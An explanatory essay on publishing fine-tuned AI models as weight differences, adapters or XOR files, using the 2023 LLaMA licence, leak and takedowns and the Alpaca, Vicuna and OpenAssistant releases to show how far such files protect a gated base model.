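# Releasing fine-tuned AI models as weight differences, and what this does for control of open models

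## What a weight difference is and when it could protect a restricted model

A weight difference is a file that records how a modified AI model's weights differ from those of the original model. Anyone who has the original can add the difference to it and run the modified model, but the file can't be run on its own. Developers began publishing these files in 2023, when Meta's licence for its language model LLaMA barred them from redistributing it. Many of the small add-on files that people now share for restricted models work on the same principle.

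The weights are the numbers a model learns through repeated adjustment in training. A mid-sized language model has several billion of them. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)'s *Glossary* defines weights as "numerical parameters within an AI model" that help determine its output, and includes those of fine-tuned models. Anyone who has the weights and the matching code can run the model on their own computer and change it as they like. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and most of what that money buys is contained in the weights.

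Few people can pay for that, so most start from an existing model, called the base model. Fine-tuning means training the base model further, usually with far less data and computing than the original training took, to make it better at something such as legal drafting or conversation. Because fine-tuning changes the base model's weights only slightly, a developer who publishes a complete fine-tuned model also publishes something very close to the base.

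Publishing complete fine-tuned weights can be a problem when the base model is restricted. A licence sets out what a user may do with the weights, and it may forbid commercial use or redistribution. A base model is gated if users must identify themselves, accept terms or win approval before downloading the official copy. A fine-tuner who posts complete weights on an open web page lets anyone bypass the gate, and may also break the licence. Publishing only the difference is an attempt to avoid both problems.

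### The subtraction

Two lines of arithmetic describe the method. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *DeltaDQ*, give the subtraction, and *D-QRELO* (2026) gives both directions:

difference = fine-tuned weights − base weights

fine-tuned weights = base weights + difference

Take a model with three weights instead of billions:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
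| Fine-tuned | 0.52 | −0.20 | 0.07 |
| Difference | 0.02 | 0 | −0.03 |

The fine-tuner publishes only the bottom row. A user who has the top row adds the two and gets the middle one. A user without it learns that the first weight rose by 0.02, but it could have risen from 0.50 to 0.52 or from −0.31 to −0.29. (Some releases in 2023 combined the files with exclusive-or, an operation on the raw bits, in place of subtraction; the user's position is the same.)

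The sum is correct only if the two files match weight for weight, and sometimes they don't. A fine-tuner who adds new words or symbols to a model's vocabulary also adds rows to the token embedding, the table that turns pieces of text into numbers, and the base has nothing to subtract from those new rows. *ULPack* (2026), a paper on compressing model files, reports this problem with a public fine-tune of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The comparison had to omit the resized embedding and use the 147 remaining blocks of weights whose shapes matched.

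In practice, a script adds the difference to the original weights. The instructions for FastChat, the software project behind the 2023 chatbot Vicuna, were to get the original LLaMA weights, convert them to a standard format and run one command that downloaded the difference and saved the finished model. This took about 30 GB of computer memory for the version with 7 billion weights and about 60 GB for the one with 13 billion, though a slower mode stayed under 16 GB. LMSYS, the group that built Vicuna, warned in its *Vicuna Model Card* that the difference file "cannot be used directly".

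### Why anyone would publish a file this large

A full difference saves no space. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) points out that it holds one number for every weight in the base. Without compression, a number close to zero takes up as many bytes as any other. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights and its difference are each about 14 GB, so the user downloads 28 GB to obtain a 14 GB model and needs enough memory to combine them. In 2023 the purpose of releasing a difference was legal. FastChat said it released the first Vicuna weights this way "to comply with the LLaMA model license".

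Compression has since made differences useful in practice too, mostly for companies that run many fine-tuned versions of one model. Lossless compression, which restores every number exactly, helps only modestly. In the GPT-2 test, an existing method, FM-Delta, shrank 343 MB to 234 MB, or 68% of the original size. Lossy methods can shrink a difference much more because they restore only an approximate copy. Jiang and colleagues drop most entries of the difference at random, scale up the rest to compensate, and store them at lower precision. On WizardMath-7B, a model tuned for mathematics, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.0% at 16-fold compression and to 52.7% at 128-fold. They found that a difference tolerates this compression better than a complete model does, since its contributions to each output value are small and lie in a narrow range. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates*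 (2025) stores only one bit per weight, which records whether the weight went up or down, plus one list of step sizes for each block.

Storing fine-tuned models as differences saves space because the base is stored only once. *D-QRELO* gives the total storage for K fine-tuned models as (1 + ρK) times the size of one model, where ρ is the fraction to which compression reduces each difference. Ten fine-tunes of a 14 GB model would take up 140 GB as complete copies, but only about 23 GB as one base and ten differences, each compressed to a sixteenth of full size.

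### Low-rank adapters

There is another way to get a small file, which is to allow only small changes in the first place. Hu and colleagues, at Microsoft, introduced low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, for this purpose. Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves each of these as it is and trains two thin matrices beside it. In their notation the original matrix is W₀ and the adapted one is

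W = W₀ + BA

where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and their product BA has the same shape as W₀. The shared inner dimension is the rank, r. B starts out as all zeros, so at the beginning of training the adapter changes nothing, and only A and B learn from then on. The file that holds them is an adapter.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 entries, and so does a full difference for it. At rank 8, the adapter's two matrices, B (4,096 × 8) and A (8 × 4,096), have 65,536 entries together, or 0.4% of the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as the rank multiplied by the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs. Doubling the rank therefore doubles the number of entries in the adapter.

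The drawback is that BA's 16.8 million entries are all computed from 65,536 numbers, so BA can represent only a limited set of changes. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that fine-tuning mostly needs such changes, and their results supported this on the tasks they tried. On GPT-3, whose matrices have a rank of up to 12,288, a rank of one or two could be enough. Jiang and colleagues object that full fine-tuning is still more accurate on many complex tasks, which is one reason people still use full-size differences.

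For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, using rank-4 updates to some of the matrices cut the file for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. Hu and colleagues add in a footnote that a user still needs the 350 GB base model to run an adapted version. Storing a hundred adapted versions therefore takes about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for a hundred separate models.

So an adapter is a compact weight difference, and multiplying B by A gives the full-size version. It depends on the base for the same reason, but here the dependence is a side effect of a format people already want because the files are small. A user can also add the difference to the base once and save the result. These merged weights are as large as the base and run without a separate copy of it.

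### What a gate does

A weight difference has no access controls of its own. It can restrict use only by requiring people to obtain the base model, so any protection depends on how the base model's developer has set up access to that model.

Hugging Face runs the main website on which developers share models. Its guide *Gated models* says that a developer can approve requests for a model's files automatically or manually. Under automatic approval, anyone with an account gets the files as soon as they agree to share their username and email address. Under manual approval, the developer accepts or rejects each request. The developer may also ask for a company name or a country, and may refuse users whose internet address places them in the European Union. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on the site, found that a username and an email address are often enough to get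 access. Meta's *Hugging Face*, the download instructions for its Llama models, describes a stricter arrangement in which users fill in their details, accept the licence and wait up to a few days for a review.

Three functions are in play here, and they come apart.

A gate can keep people out only if it sometimes refuses them, so automatic approval does little except deter people who will not make an account. Manual approval does cause friction. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) sorted user discussions on Hugging Face by subject and counted 85 about permission to access a model, compared with 61 about how to call a model from code and 60 about how to deploy one.

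It can record that a user agreed to terms. In Hugging Face's own example, the form includes a checkbox that reads "I agree to use this model for non-commercial use ONLY". This works just as well when approval is automatic, because it is useful for recording agreement, not for refusing users.

Requiring users to request access also gives the developer a list of them. Hugging Face lets a developer download this list, with each person's username, full name, email address, the time of the request and whether it succeeded. But every approved user receives the same files, so if a copy turns up somewhere else, nothing in it identifies who passed it on.

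A developer can also withdraw approval at any time, which stops further downloads from that account but doesn't remove files already on the user's disk. Bengio and colleagues write that when anyone can download a model's weights, hosting sites can still take the model down, which is a real barrier for casual users, but no one can recall the existing copies.

Even so, a gate lets a developer choose who gets the weights, which open release does not. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that openly released weights reach hobbyists and well-funded attackers at the same time, with no way to admit some and exclude others. For models in the middle of their risk scale, they suggest alternatives, including "controlled download for approved users". A fine-tuner who publishes the complete weights of a fine-tuned version without a gate undoes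 that selection, whereas publishing only the weight difference might preserve it.

### Four conditions

How much has to go right depends on what the fine-tuner wants. One who wants only to avoid handing out someone else's weights has done that by publishing the difference, whatever other people do next (whether a court would see it that way is a separate matter). Assent and the user list need a little more, namely that users fetch the base from its official page. Keeping out people who lack permission is much more demanding. For that, four things must all be true:

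1. **People without permission cannot get the base elsewhere.** A leak supplies the missing half, and so does a re-upload, meaning a copy of the weights that someone other than the original developer publishes, with or without permission. From then on the difference works for everybody.

2. **The published files do not disclose the base.** A bare difference of 0.02 gives little away. But real releases contain more than bare differences. A fine-tuner who has enlarged the token embedding and cannot subtract it might publish that table whole, and its rows for the old vocabulary would be the base's own rows, slightly altered.

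3. **The difference does not work on an ungated base.** A computer will add any two files whose shapes match. Suppose an ungated model happens to have the weights (0.49, −0.21, 0.11). Adding the difference from the example gives (0.51, −0.21, 0.08), which is close to the fine-tuned model. Starting from an unrelated model with (−0.31, 0.44, 0.02), the same addition gives (−0.29, 0.44, −0.01), which is nowhere near it. Much therefore hangs on whether the base has close relatives in the open, and on how close they need to be for the sum to be any use.

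4. **Nobody publishes the merged weights.** Every user who applies the difference as instructed has a complete, working model on disk at the end. If one of them uploads it, later users need neither the difference nor the gate.

If the last condition is breached, a single upload of a fine-tuned model can also expose the gated base. Once the merged weights and the difference are both public, anyone can subtract the difference from the merged weights to recover each base weight (0.52 − 0.02 = 0.50), up to small rounding errors. Hu and colleagues present this step as a convenience, since a company can recover W₀ by subtracting BA and then add a different adapter.

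The restriction fails if even one person breaks the terms, though the gate may have admitted thousands who keep to them. Tse and colleagues describe this pattern for safety features. One skilled team removes them and publishes the altered model, and users who could never have done it themselves download the result. Merging a difference is far easier than removing safety features, because it takes only a single command and some memory.

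## LLaMA in early 2023: the licence, the access form and the leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, a family of four language models with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta argued in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that small models need far less computing power to test and retrain, so researchers without large data centres could study them. It also called such models "ideal for fine-tuning". Meta therefore expected people to make modified versions, so what people could do with those versions mattered from the start.

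Meta would grant access to the weights "on a case-by-case basis" to academic researchers, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories, rather than post them on an open web page. Meta said it made the licence non-commercial "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

Applicants filled in a Google form linked from *LLaMA*, the public repository that held the code for running the model. If Meta approved the request, it emailed the applicant a signed link, a web address with a built-in code that authorises the download. The applicant pasted this link into a script, which fetched the files. This manual approval process was stricter on paper than many that developers use today, but it is less clear how strict it was in practice. The Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg in June to ask how many researchers Meta had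 approved and by what criteria, and referred to the release's "seemingly minimal protections".

### What the licence allowed

The software company Wind River has a copy of Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* on one of its websites. Under its opening lines, a user agrees to the terms by clicking "I Accept" or by using the software, as one would expect on an access form. But the copy has no date, version number or reference to Meta's Google form, so the terms that applicants accepted in February 2023 may have differed in detail.

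In Section 1a, Meta grants the user a free copyright licence to "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" of the software, but only for non-commercial research. A derivative work is a new work based on an existing one. A fine-tuned model looks like an example, though whether it legally is one depends partly on whether copyright protects weights at all. The same section makes the licence personal, non-transferable and non-sublicensable, which means the user cannot pass their permission on to somebody else. Any attempt to sublicense without Meta's written consent is void and ends the licence immediately.

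Under Section 2 of the licence, users may not modify, copy or distribute the software for "any commercial or production purposes", or for military uses, surveillance or biometric processing. The ban extends to derivative works and to text that the model generates. Users must also not "permit, assist or cause any third party" to do any of this.

Under section 3, anyone who distributes copies or derivative works must include a copy of the licence and a line crediting Meta's copyright.

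On their face, these terms do not outright forbid people from distributing models based on LLaMA. Section 1a lists "distribute" among the three things Meta permits, section 2 restricts distribution by purpose, and section 3 would be pointless if nobody could distribute a derivative. On this reading, a university group could have posted a complete fine-tuned model for other researchers, provided it enclosed the licence and the credit line and kept the whole thing non-commercial. Later in 2023, however, fine-tuners took the terms to mean that they could not distribute such models. FastChat, for example, gave compliance with the licence as its reason for publishing Vicuna as a difference.

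Even if the group had every right to post its model, a researcher who downloads it without ever having applied to Meta may have no right to use it. Downloading makes a copy, which needs permission if copyright applies. The group can't give that permission, because its own licence is personal and doesn't allow sublicensing. Some open-source licences give every recipient a fresh licence directly from the original owner, but Meta's agreement has no such clause.

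A person can accept the agreement "by using the Software", so the downloader could argue that reading the enclosed copy and starting to use the model creates a direct licence from Meta. This argument is not strong, because the agreement covers software "made available by Meta", and this copy came from someone else. It would also be strange for Meta to review applicants one by one if anyone could become a licensee by opening a file. The three sections make better sense together if an approved user may share a derivative only with others whom Meta has also approved, such as collaborators at another university, and includes the licence as a reminder of the terms.

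The licence does not forbid all distribution of LLaMA-based models, but a group could reasonably conclude from it that posting them for everyone was unsafe. The penalties also encouraged caution. Any breach ends the licence automatically under section 7, so a group that misjudged the terms would lose its own right to use LLaMA. Under section 6 it would also have to cover Meta's losses and legal fees. A group that posted complete weights openly could hardly be sure that no company would use them commercially, and if one did, Meta might say that the group had assisted a third party.

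A weight difference avoids much of this, because each recipient gets the base model from Meta under a licence in their own name. It is harder to say whether the difference is itself a derivative work. The agreement is little help here, because it never mentions weights and defines the software as any "computer program, algorithm, source code, object code, or software" that Meta makes available under the licence.

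### The leak

On Friday 3 March, one week after the announcement, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a link to a torrent of the complete model. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so there is no central copy for a company to remove. The link spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, and several torrents were soon circulating. Someone also filed a request on Meta's GitHub page to add a torrent link to the official instructions.

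Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called LLaMA the first proprietary AI model from a major technology company to leak to the public. Meta did not deny the leak. Its spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023) reported that the company would continue with open research.

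The torrent included the download script, in which the leaker had mistakenly left the personal link emailed by Meta. Shawn Presser, an AI researcher who uses the name shawwn, found that the link worked. Presser wrote in *llama-dl*, a GitHub repository put up around 4 March, that anyone could now fetch all four sizes straight from Meta's servers in about 19 minutes, whereas the torrent took around six hours.

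Meta disabled the link within a couple of hours, the only step it could take entirely by itself. This held people up for 75 minutes. Presser posted the news at 2:43 in the morning, and at 3:58 he announced that he had changed the script to point to a full copy on Cloudflare, a commercial storage service. Downloading the 235 GB from there took about 98 minutes, which was slower than before but still several times faster than the torrent.

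The link could in principle have identified the leaker, since Meta had sent it to one applicant. But it was in the script, not the weights, and a more careful leaker would have left it out.

Presser's test also showed that the leaked files were identical to the official ones. Presser downloaded the files from Meta's server and opened them in a torrent program, which compares each piece of a file with a checksum, a short code computed from its contents. The program accepted every file and began sharing them at once. A weight difference computed from an official copy of LLaMA would therefore work equally well with a leaked one.

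Running the model did not require a research laboratory either. A commenter quoted by shawwn ran the largest version on a single data-centre chip, rented for $1.50 an hour, by storing the model's weights at lower precision. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the programmer Simon Willison ran the version with 13 billion weights on a MacBook Pro.

### The takedowns

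Meta could not recall the torrent, so it went after websites that hosted copies or pointed to them. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face to remove copies of the model, and Hugging Face complied. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, published the text of one such notice, in which the host relayed Meta's description of the upload as "an unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties", and warned users not to upload the weights. (Vice placed that upload on GitHub, which is probably a slip, given that Delangue runs Hugging Face.)

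Two weeks later, on 20 March, the firm OpSec Online sent GitHub Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which requested the removal of Presser's repository, llama-dl, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Under this American law, a website can avoid liability for users' infringements if it promptly removes material after the copyright owner complains. The notice listed only llama-dl's address, but OpSec added that, judging by a sample, "all or most of the forks" (users' own copies of the repository) infringed to the same extent. When there are more than a hundred copies, GitHub treats such a statement as covering all of them, and it applied the notice to all 403 repositories, including the original.

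GitHub took down mostly a few pages of text. In its early form, llama-dl consisted of a page of explanation and the download script, and it held no weights. Removing it made LLaMA harder to find and less convenient to download, but didn't affect the torrent or copies already on people's disks. A notice to GitHub also could not by itself remove the files from Cloudflare.

Even the removal of the script was temporary. In *DMCA Counter Notification via Email* (2023), dated 31 March, the repository's owner objected that the material infringed no copyright or exclusive right. The complainant then normally has about two weeks to sue before the host can restore the material. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* reports that GitHub restored the repository and that Meta appears to have taken no further legal action. This leaves the copyright claim undecided. Meta may have doubted that it would win, or seen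 no point in suing over a script when the weights were already widely available.

OpSec wrote in the notice that no one may distribute Meta's properties "without the express written permission of Meta". This is stock language, and a licensee could reply that section 1a of the licence gives that permission. But GitHub published the notice on 21 March, when several groups were deciding how to release their fine-tuned models, and it would not have encouraged any of them to test the permissive reading.

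Enforcement against complete copies was also uneven. In February 2025, two years after the leak, Hugging Face still hosted the version with 7 billion weights as *huggyllama/llama-7b*. According to the page, people should use the files only if they had Meta's approval and had lost their copy or had trouble converting it. The page listed 193,615 downloads in the preceding month. Automated systems often download the same model repeatedly, so this is not a count of people, but it is hard to believe that most of the downloads came from approved researchers who had lost their files. Hugging Face also listed 590 adapters for the model, whose users could get the base model they needed from the same site without filling in Meta's form.

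### What was left for a weight difference to protect

The main weight-difference releases, including Vicuna's, came from late March onward, more than three weeks after the torrent became public. The first of the four conditions, that people without permission cannot get the base model elsewhere, had therefore failed before these releases existed. *Runaway LLaMA*, written after the leak, describes Stanford researchers as still withholding the weights of Alpaca, their LLaMA-based model, while they discussed the matter with Meta.

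Meta's control over access had failed completely, in the sense that anyone determined enough could get every size of the model. The size of the full set, 235 GB, was still an obstacle, though a user who wanted only the smallest version needed about 13 GB. The licence could also still deter companies with legal departments from building products on leaked weights. Individuals had much less to fear. Presser guessed that Meta would not risk its reputation among researchers by pursuing people who merely tried the model, but warned that anyone who started charging money for it should expect to hear from Meta's lawyers.

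After the leak, Meta's restrictions mainly constrained people inclined to obey them. Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. *Runaway LLaMA* makes a similar complaint, that bad actors would use the leaked files while conscientious researchers kept to Meta's rules. Fine-tuners who published weight differences were among those keeping to the rules. They avoided becoming a new source of LLaMA's weights, but they could not check where their users got the original weights.

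In their letter, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called the "leak" (their quotation marks) regrettable but predictable. They acknowledged that full access to a model allows research that is harder to do on closed systems. But they asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use LLaMA through an online service, or in a restricted environment on Meta's own computers. Either would have kept the weights under Meta's control. Either would also have ruled out weight differences as fine-tuners used them in 2023, because users can't add a difference to a base model that stays on someone else's server.

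## Alpaca, Vicuna and OpenAssistant: the 2023 releases

In March 2023, soon after the leak, a research group at Stanford had fine-tuned a LLaMA model but was unsure whether it could publish the weights. *Alpaca*, by Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, describes how they made the model. They used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers for less than $500. They then trained the smallest version of LLaMA on these examples for three hours on eight data-centre chips, for less than $100. The five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

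The group immediately published the recipe and the data and put a demonstration online, but held back the weights. It said it intended to release the weights and had "reached out to Meta to obtain guidance", both for Alpaca and for fine-tuned versions of the larger LLaMA models.

Taori and colleagues admitted that Alpaca could write misinformation and was not ready for general use. But they argued that once the recipe was public, the weights added "minimal further risk, given the simplicity of the recipe", so fear of misuse was not why they held the weights back. The computing figures support their argument. Fine-tuning Alpaca took three hours on eight chips, or 24 hours of chip time, whereas the original training of LLaMA's smallest version took 82,000, according to the announcement of a rival model, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023). Anyone who had LLaMA could remake Alpaca for under $600, whether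 or not Stanford released anything more.

The group restricted Alpaca to academic research because LLaMA's licence was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms forbade using its models to develop competitors, and the group had not designed adequate safety measures. Publishing a weight difference could help only with the LLaMA licence.

### Alpaca's difference file

The group, which calls itself Tatsu Lab on Hugging Face, uploaded a weight difference on 13 April, a month after the announcement, according to the change log of its *alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023). Meta may have refused permission to release the complete weights, or may never have answered. The group also had a precedent, because LMSYS had released Vicuna as a difference two weeks earlier.

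Stanford gave the weight difference its own licence. The download page, Tatsu Lab's *Stanford Alpaca-7B*, lists it under CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt a work for non-commercial purposes if they credit its makers. The project's main repository, Tatsu Lab's *Stanford Alpaca*, has separate licence files for the code, the data and the difference. Stanford therefore seems to have treated the difference as its own work, which it could license as it liked, rather than as a part of LLaMA covered by Meta's agreement.

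Meta's licence for the base model was personal, but Stanford's Creative Commons licence for the weight difference extended to every recipient. People could therefore pass the difference on to anyone, including people Meta had never approved. A user who combined the two files still needed a licence from Meta for the base. Both licences ruled out commercial use, so in practice they did not conflict.

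Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) published a script, *weight_diff.py*, with one function that makes the weight difference and another that undoes it. The first loads LLaMA and Alpaca and subtracts LLaMA's weights from Alpaca's, one tensor (a block of weights) at a time. The second, which users run, adds LLaMA's weights back to recover Alpaca. Both functions use 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes per weight. A difference for 6.7 billion weights therefore takes up about 27 GB, twice as much as LLaMA stored at two bytes per weight.

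Alpaca's vocabulary has a padding token that LLaMA's lacks, so its token embedding table has an extra row. Before subtracting, the script adds a row to LLaMA's table, using the same function as the training code. Every row of Alpaca's table then has a matching row to subtract, so the published file does not expose LLaMA's own rows.

After the addition, the script sums all the weights of the recovered model and checks that the total is within 0.01 of 50637.1836. A damaged download or the wrong version of LLaMA would usually fail this test, but two errors that cancel out would pass, as would the right numbers in the wrong order. The programmers noted beside the check that it was "not a rigorous, cryptographically strong integrity check". A pass indicates that a user has the right base model, but not that they have permission to use it, since the leaked copy would also pass.

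Last, the script prompts the recovered model to list three technologies that make life easier, to check that it works. Users can also have the script save the merged weights to disk so they don't have to repeat the addition.

### OpenAssistant and exclusive-or

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build a free chatbot, fine-tuned the LLaMA model with about 30 billion weights. Its developers read Meta's licence strictly and wrote that it was "not possible to directly distribute LLaMA-based models". They combined the fine-tuned model's files with the original LLaMA files using exclusive-or (XOR) instead of subtraction.

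Exclusive-or compares two numbers bit by bit, giving 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. Applying exclusive-or to the result and either number gives the other number, so the same operation encodes and decodes. In *What exactly does xor_codec.py do?*, a user named vgoklani asked the project to explain its script, and someone replied with a toy example. If LLaMA's weights are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the published file contains 0, 0, 6, 2, 12, exclusive-or gives the fine-tuned model's weights, 1, 2, 5, 6, 9.

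Real weights are not whole numbers, but a computer still stores them as bits. In the common 16-bit format, 0.5 is stored as 3800 in hexadecimal, where each character stands for four bits. The next larger number the format can represent is stored as 3801.

| | Value | Hexadecimal | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 | 3800 | 0011 1000 0000 0000 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.50049 | 3801 | 0011 1000 0000 0001 |
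| Published file | | 0001 | 0000 0000 0000 0001 |

The entry 0001 means "flip the last bit", not "add a small amount", so it works properly only on the base for which OpenAssistant computed it. Suppose a user's base has 37FF in that position, which is 0.49976, the next number below 0.5. Flipping the last bit gives 37FE, or 0.49951, which lowers the weight even though fine-tuning raised it. With an ordinary difference, the user would have added 0.00049 and got 0.50024, which is close to the intended 0.50049.

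An error that small in a single weight would do no harm. The way the script reads files is a much greater danger, because it takes 4,096 bytes at a time from each file and combines them purely by position, without identifying the weights. Two copies of LLaMA may have identical weights but slightly different file layouts, because different versions of the conversion software wrote them. From the first mismatch onward, the script may then combine each byte with an unrelated one, producing noise.

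OpenAssistant therefore had to ensure that every user's files were identical to its own. Its instructions list the exact versions of 24 software packages and warn that the wrong version of any dependency could produce weights incompatible with the XOR files. Users compute checksums for five of Meta's original files, then for 14 files after conversion, and finally for 14 files of the finished model. Unlike Stanford's total, these checksums would reveal a single changed bit. OpenAssistant had tested the process only on Linux, and some users reported that it failed on Windows.

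Subtraction is more forgiving, but it isn't always exact. If two numbers have the same sign and neither is more than twice the other, a computer can store their difference exactly, and adding it back to the base weight restores the fine-tuned weight to the last bit. Most weights should meet this condition, because fine-tuning moves most of them only slightly. For the rest, the difference may be rounded. In an extreme case, a 16-bit weight drops from 0.5 to 0.0001. The true difference is −0.4999, but the nearest available numbers are −0.5 and −0.49976. The computer stores −0.5, and a user who adds it to the base weight gets 0 instead of 0.0001. With 32-bit numbers, which Stanford used, such errors are thousands of times smaller, but the file is twice as large.

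Exclusive-or avoids rounding, but it can expose a small part of the fine-tuned file. If that file is longer than the base file, for instance because the model has a larger vocabulary, the script fills the missing part of the base with zeros. Exclusive-or with zero changes nothing, so the published file contains the extra bytes unmasked. Because the script goes by position, these are the last bytes in the file, and they may belong to ordinary weights that differ only slightly from LLaMA's. The number of exposed bytes is at most the difference in length between the two files, which for a few new words is a tiny part of the model.

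Exclusive-or (XOR) ties a release to its base more tightly than subtraction does, because decoding an XOR file requires a byte-for-byte copy of the base weights. This would have been an advantage if the leak had not already spread those weights.

When someone in vgoklani's discussion remarked that Meta could just support open research, a member of the OpenAssistant project agreed but said Meta didn't, "so for now we distribute XORs to comply with their license". The project released a second LLaMA-based model in the same form on 28 April, according to the change log of OpenAssistant's *oasst-sft-7-llama-30b-xor* (2023).

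### Where users got LLaMA

Some users requested LLaMA from Meta, as the method assumes. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), a study of how an attacker can change a chatbot's behaviour by planting examples in its training data, used Vicuna-7B to measure how natural the planted text sounded. The paper reports that the researchers got LLaMA through Meta's request form in order to build Vicuna. They would have had no reason to apply to Meta if Vicuna had been released as a complete model.

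In *Prepare Vicuna Weights*, a post on Hugging Face, cleblainclb wrote of having requested LLaMA without getting any reply, and asked whether there was "an alternative that is really open". The post quotes the set-up instructions for InstructBLIP, a system that answers questions about images and needs Vicuna to run. Vicuna in turn required LLaMA, so cleblainclb could not proceed without Meta's approval.

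OpenAssistant's instructions told users that they should have the original LLaMA weights, but added that anyone who could not obtain them "may still be able to complete this process". They linked to another upload that some users had reportedly used as the base. OpenAssistant would not give technical support for this route, but it took less work than the route for people with Meta's permission, because the files were already in the right format and users could skip the software installation and conversion and go straight to step 7.

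The exclusive-or worked only if that upload matched OpenAssistant's own converted copy byte for byte. So the developers, who believed they could not legally distribute a LLaMA-based model, were directing users to what was in effect an exact copy of LLaMA.

MiniGPT-4 is another system for discussing images. Its set-up guide, *How to Prepare Vicuna Weight*, is even more casual. It says the developers "cannot distribute the weight of LLAMA" because of LLaMA's rules, but the next paragraph tells users to get the weights either by following Hugging Face's instructions "or from the Internet".

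Of these three projects' users, only the researchers who filled in the form definitely got LLaMA from Meta. We can't estimate from three examples what share of all users did so, but the examples show that developers who published weight differences, or built on them, could take the ban on distribution seriously and care much less about where users got the base model.

### Vicuna's change to merged weights

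LMSYS fine-tuned Vicuna on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on a public website. The version with 13 billion weights cost around $300 to train. LMSYS says it released the first weight differences on 30 March, the day it announced the model, though The Decoder reported that the weights came out after the code. On 22 June, LMSYS switched to publishing complete models.

Other people had published merged Vicuna weights much earlier. LMSYS released an improved difference, version 1.1, on 12 April. The same day, TheBloke, a Hugging Face user who repackaged other people's models, uploaded merged weights to a new repository. TheBloke explained in *Vicuna 13B 1.1 HF* that these came from adding the difference to the original LLaMA with LMSYS's own code, and linked to smaller versions for home computers that used 4 bits per weight.

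The upload also exposed LLaMA 13B itself, since anyone could now recover it by subtracting the published difference from the merged weights. This had little practical effect because LLaMA had already leaked, but a restricted base model that had never leaked would have become public on the first day.

LMSYS knew about TheBloke's merged copy. On the page where LMSYS published the weight difference, the user liyang31163150 asked for the complete weights in a discussion titled *Can you provide the merged version(with llama version)*. Someone, apparently TheBloke, replied that LMSYS "can't provide an already-merged version due to license issues" and linked to TheBloke's copy. Lianmin Zheng, one of Vicuna's lead developers, then closed the discussion, and the link stayed up.

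In June LMSYS began to publish merged weights itself. Users no longer had to get LLaMA separately, but LMSYS kept LLaMA's limits on use. Version 1.3 came in three sizes, with about 7, 13 and 33 billion weights. It was still based on the first LLaMA, as Meta did not release Llama 2, which had a more permissive licence, until 18 July. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), which announced version 1.3, lists all three sizes as non-commercial. The *Vicuna* entry in the European Open Source AI Index, which tracks how open different models are, quotes LMSYS's instruction to use Vicuna under LLaMA's licence.

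LMSYS gave no reason for this in its announcement or its version notes. The announcement mentions only that the weights "are now available", and the notes record the change in one line. TheBloke's copy had by then been online for ten weeks, so the developers may have concluded that Meta would not object, or that the weight difference no longer served any purpose. They may also have grown tired of supporting it. The same notes mention frequent questions about faults in how the model divided up text, some of which arose because users had converted LLaMA incorrectly. Merged weights would remove that source of error. LMSYS may also have changed its reading of the licence or had an understanding with Meta, but neither document contains evidence of this.

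LMSYS later adopted TheBloke's copy as well, officially releasing the merged weights that licence problems had supposedly prevented it from making. The change log of LMSYS's *vicuna-13b-v1.1* (2023) begins with TheBloke's uploads of 12 April, and Zheng's edits start on 13 July. On the page for the merged weights, LMSYS thanks TheBloke "for hosting this merged version of weights earlier".

Licence terms also became distorted as copies multiplied. Another merged copy, labelled "delta v1.1 merge", has a model card for LMSYS's Vicuna that lists the licence as Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that permits commercial use. A company that found this copy first could easily conclude that it was allowed to build a product on the model.

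### How common the practice became

By the end of April, developers were publishing weight differences for models built on earlier fine-tunes. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, trained Vicuna further on human preferences. It released the result, StableVicuna, on 28 April, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI's new open-source chatbot uses ChatGPT's special sauce*.

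Stability AI built StableVicuna from Vicuna but released it as a difference from the original LLaMA, so users needed one difference instead of two. This works because the changes from LLaMA to Vicuna and from Vicuna to StableVicuna can be added together. Stability AI told users to apply to Meta for the LLaMA weights and mentioned no alternatives. It described StableVicuna as "open source", although nobody could run the model from the difference alone.

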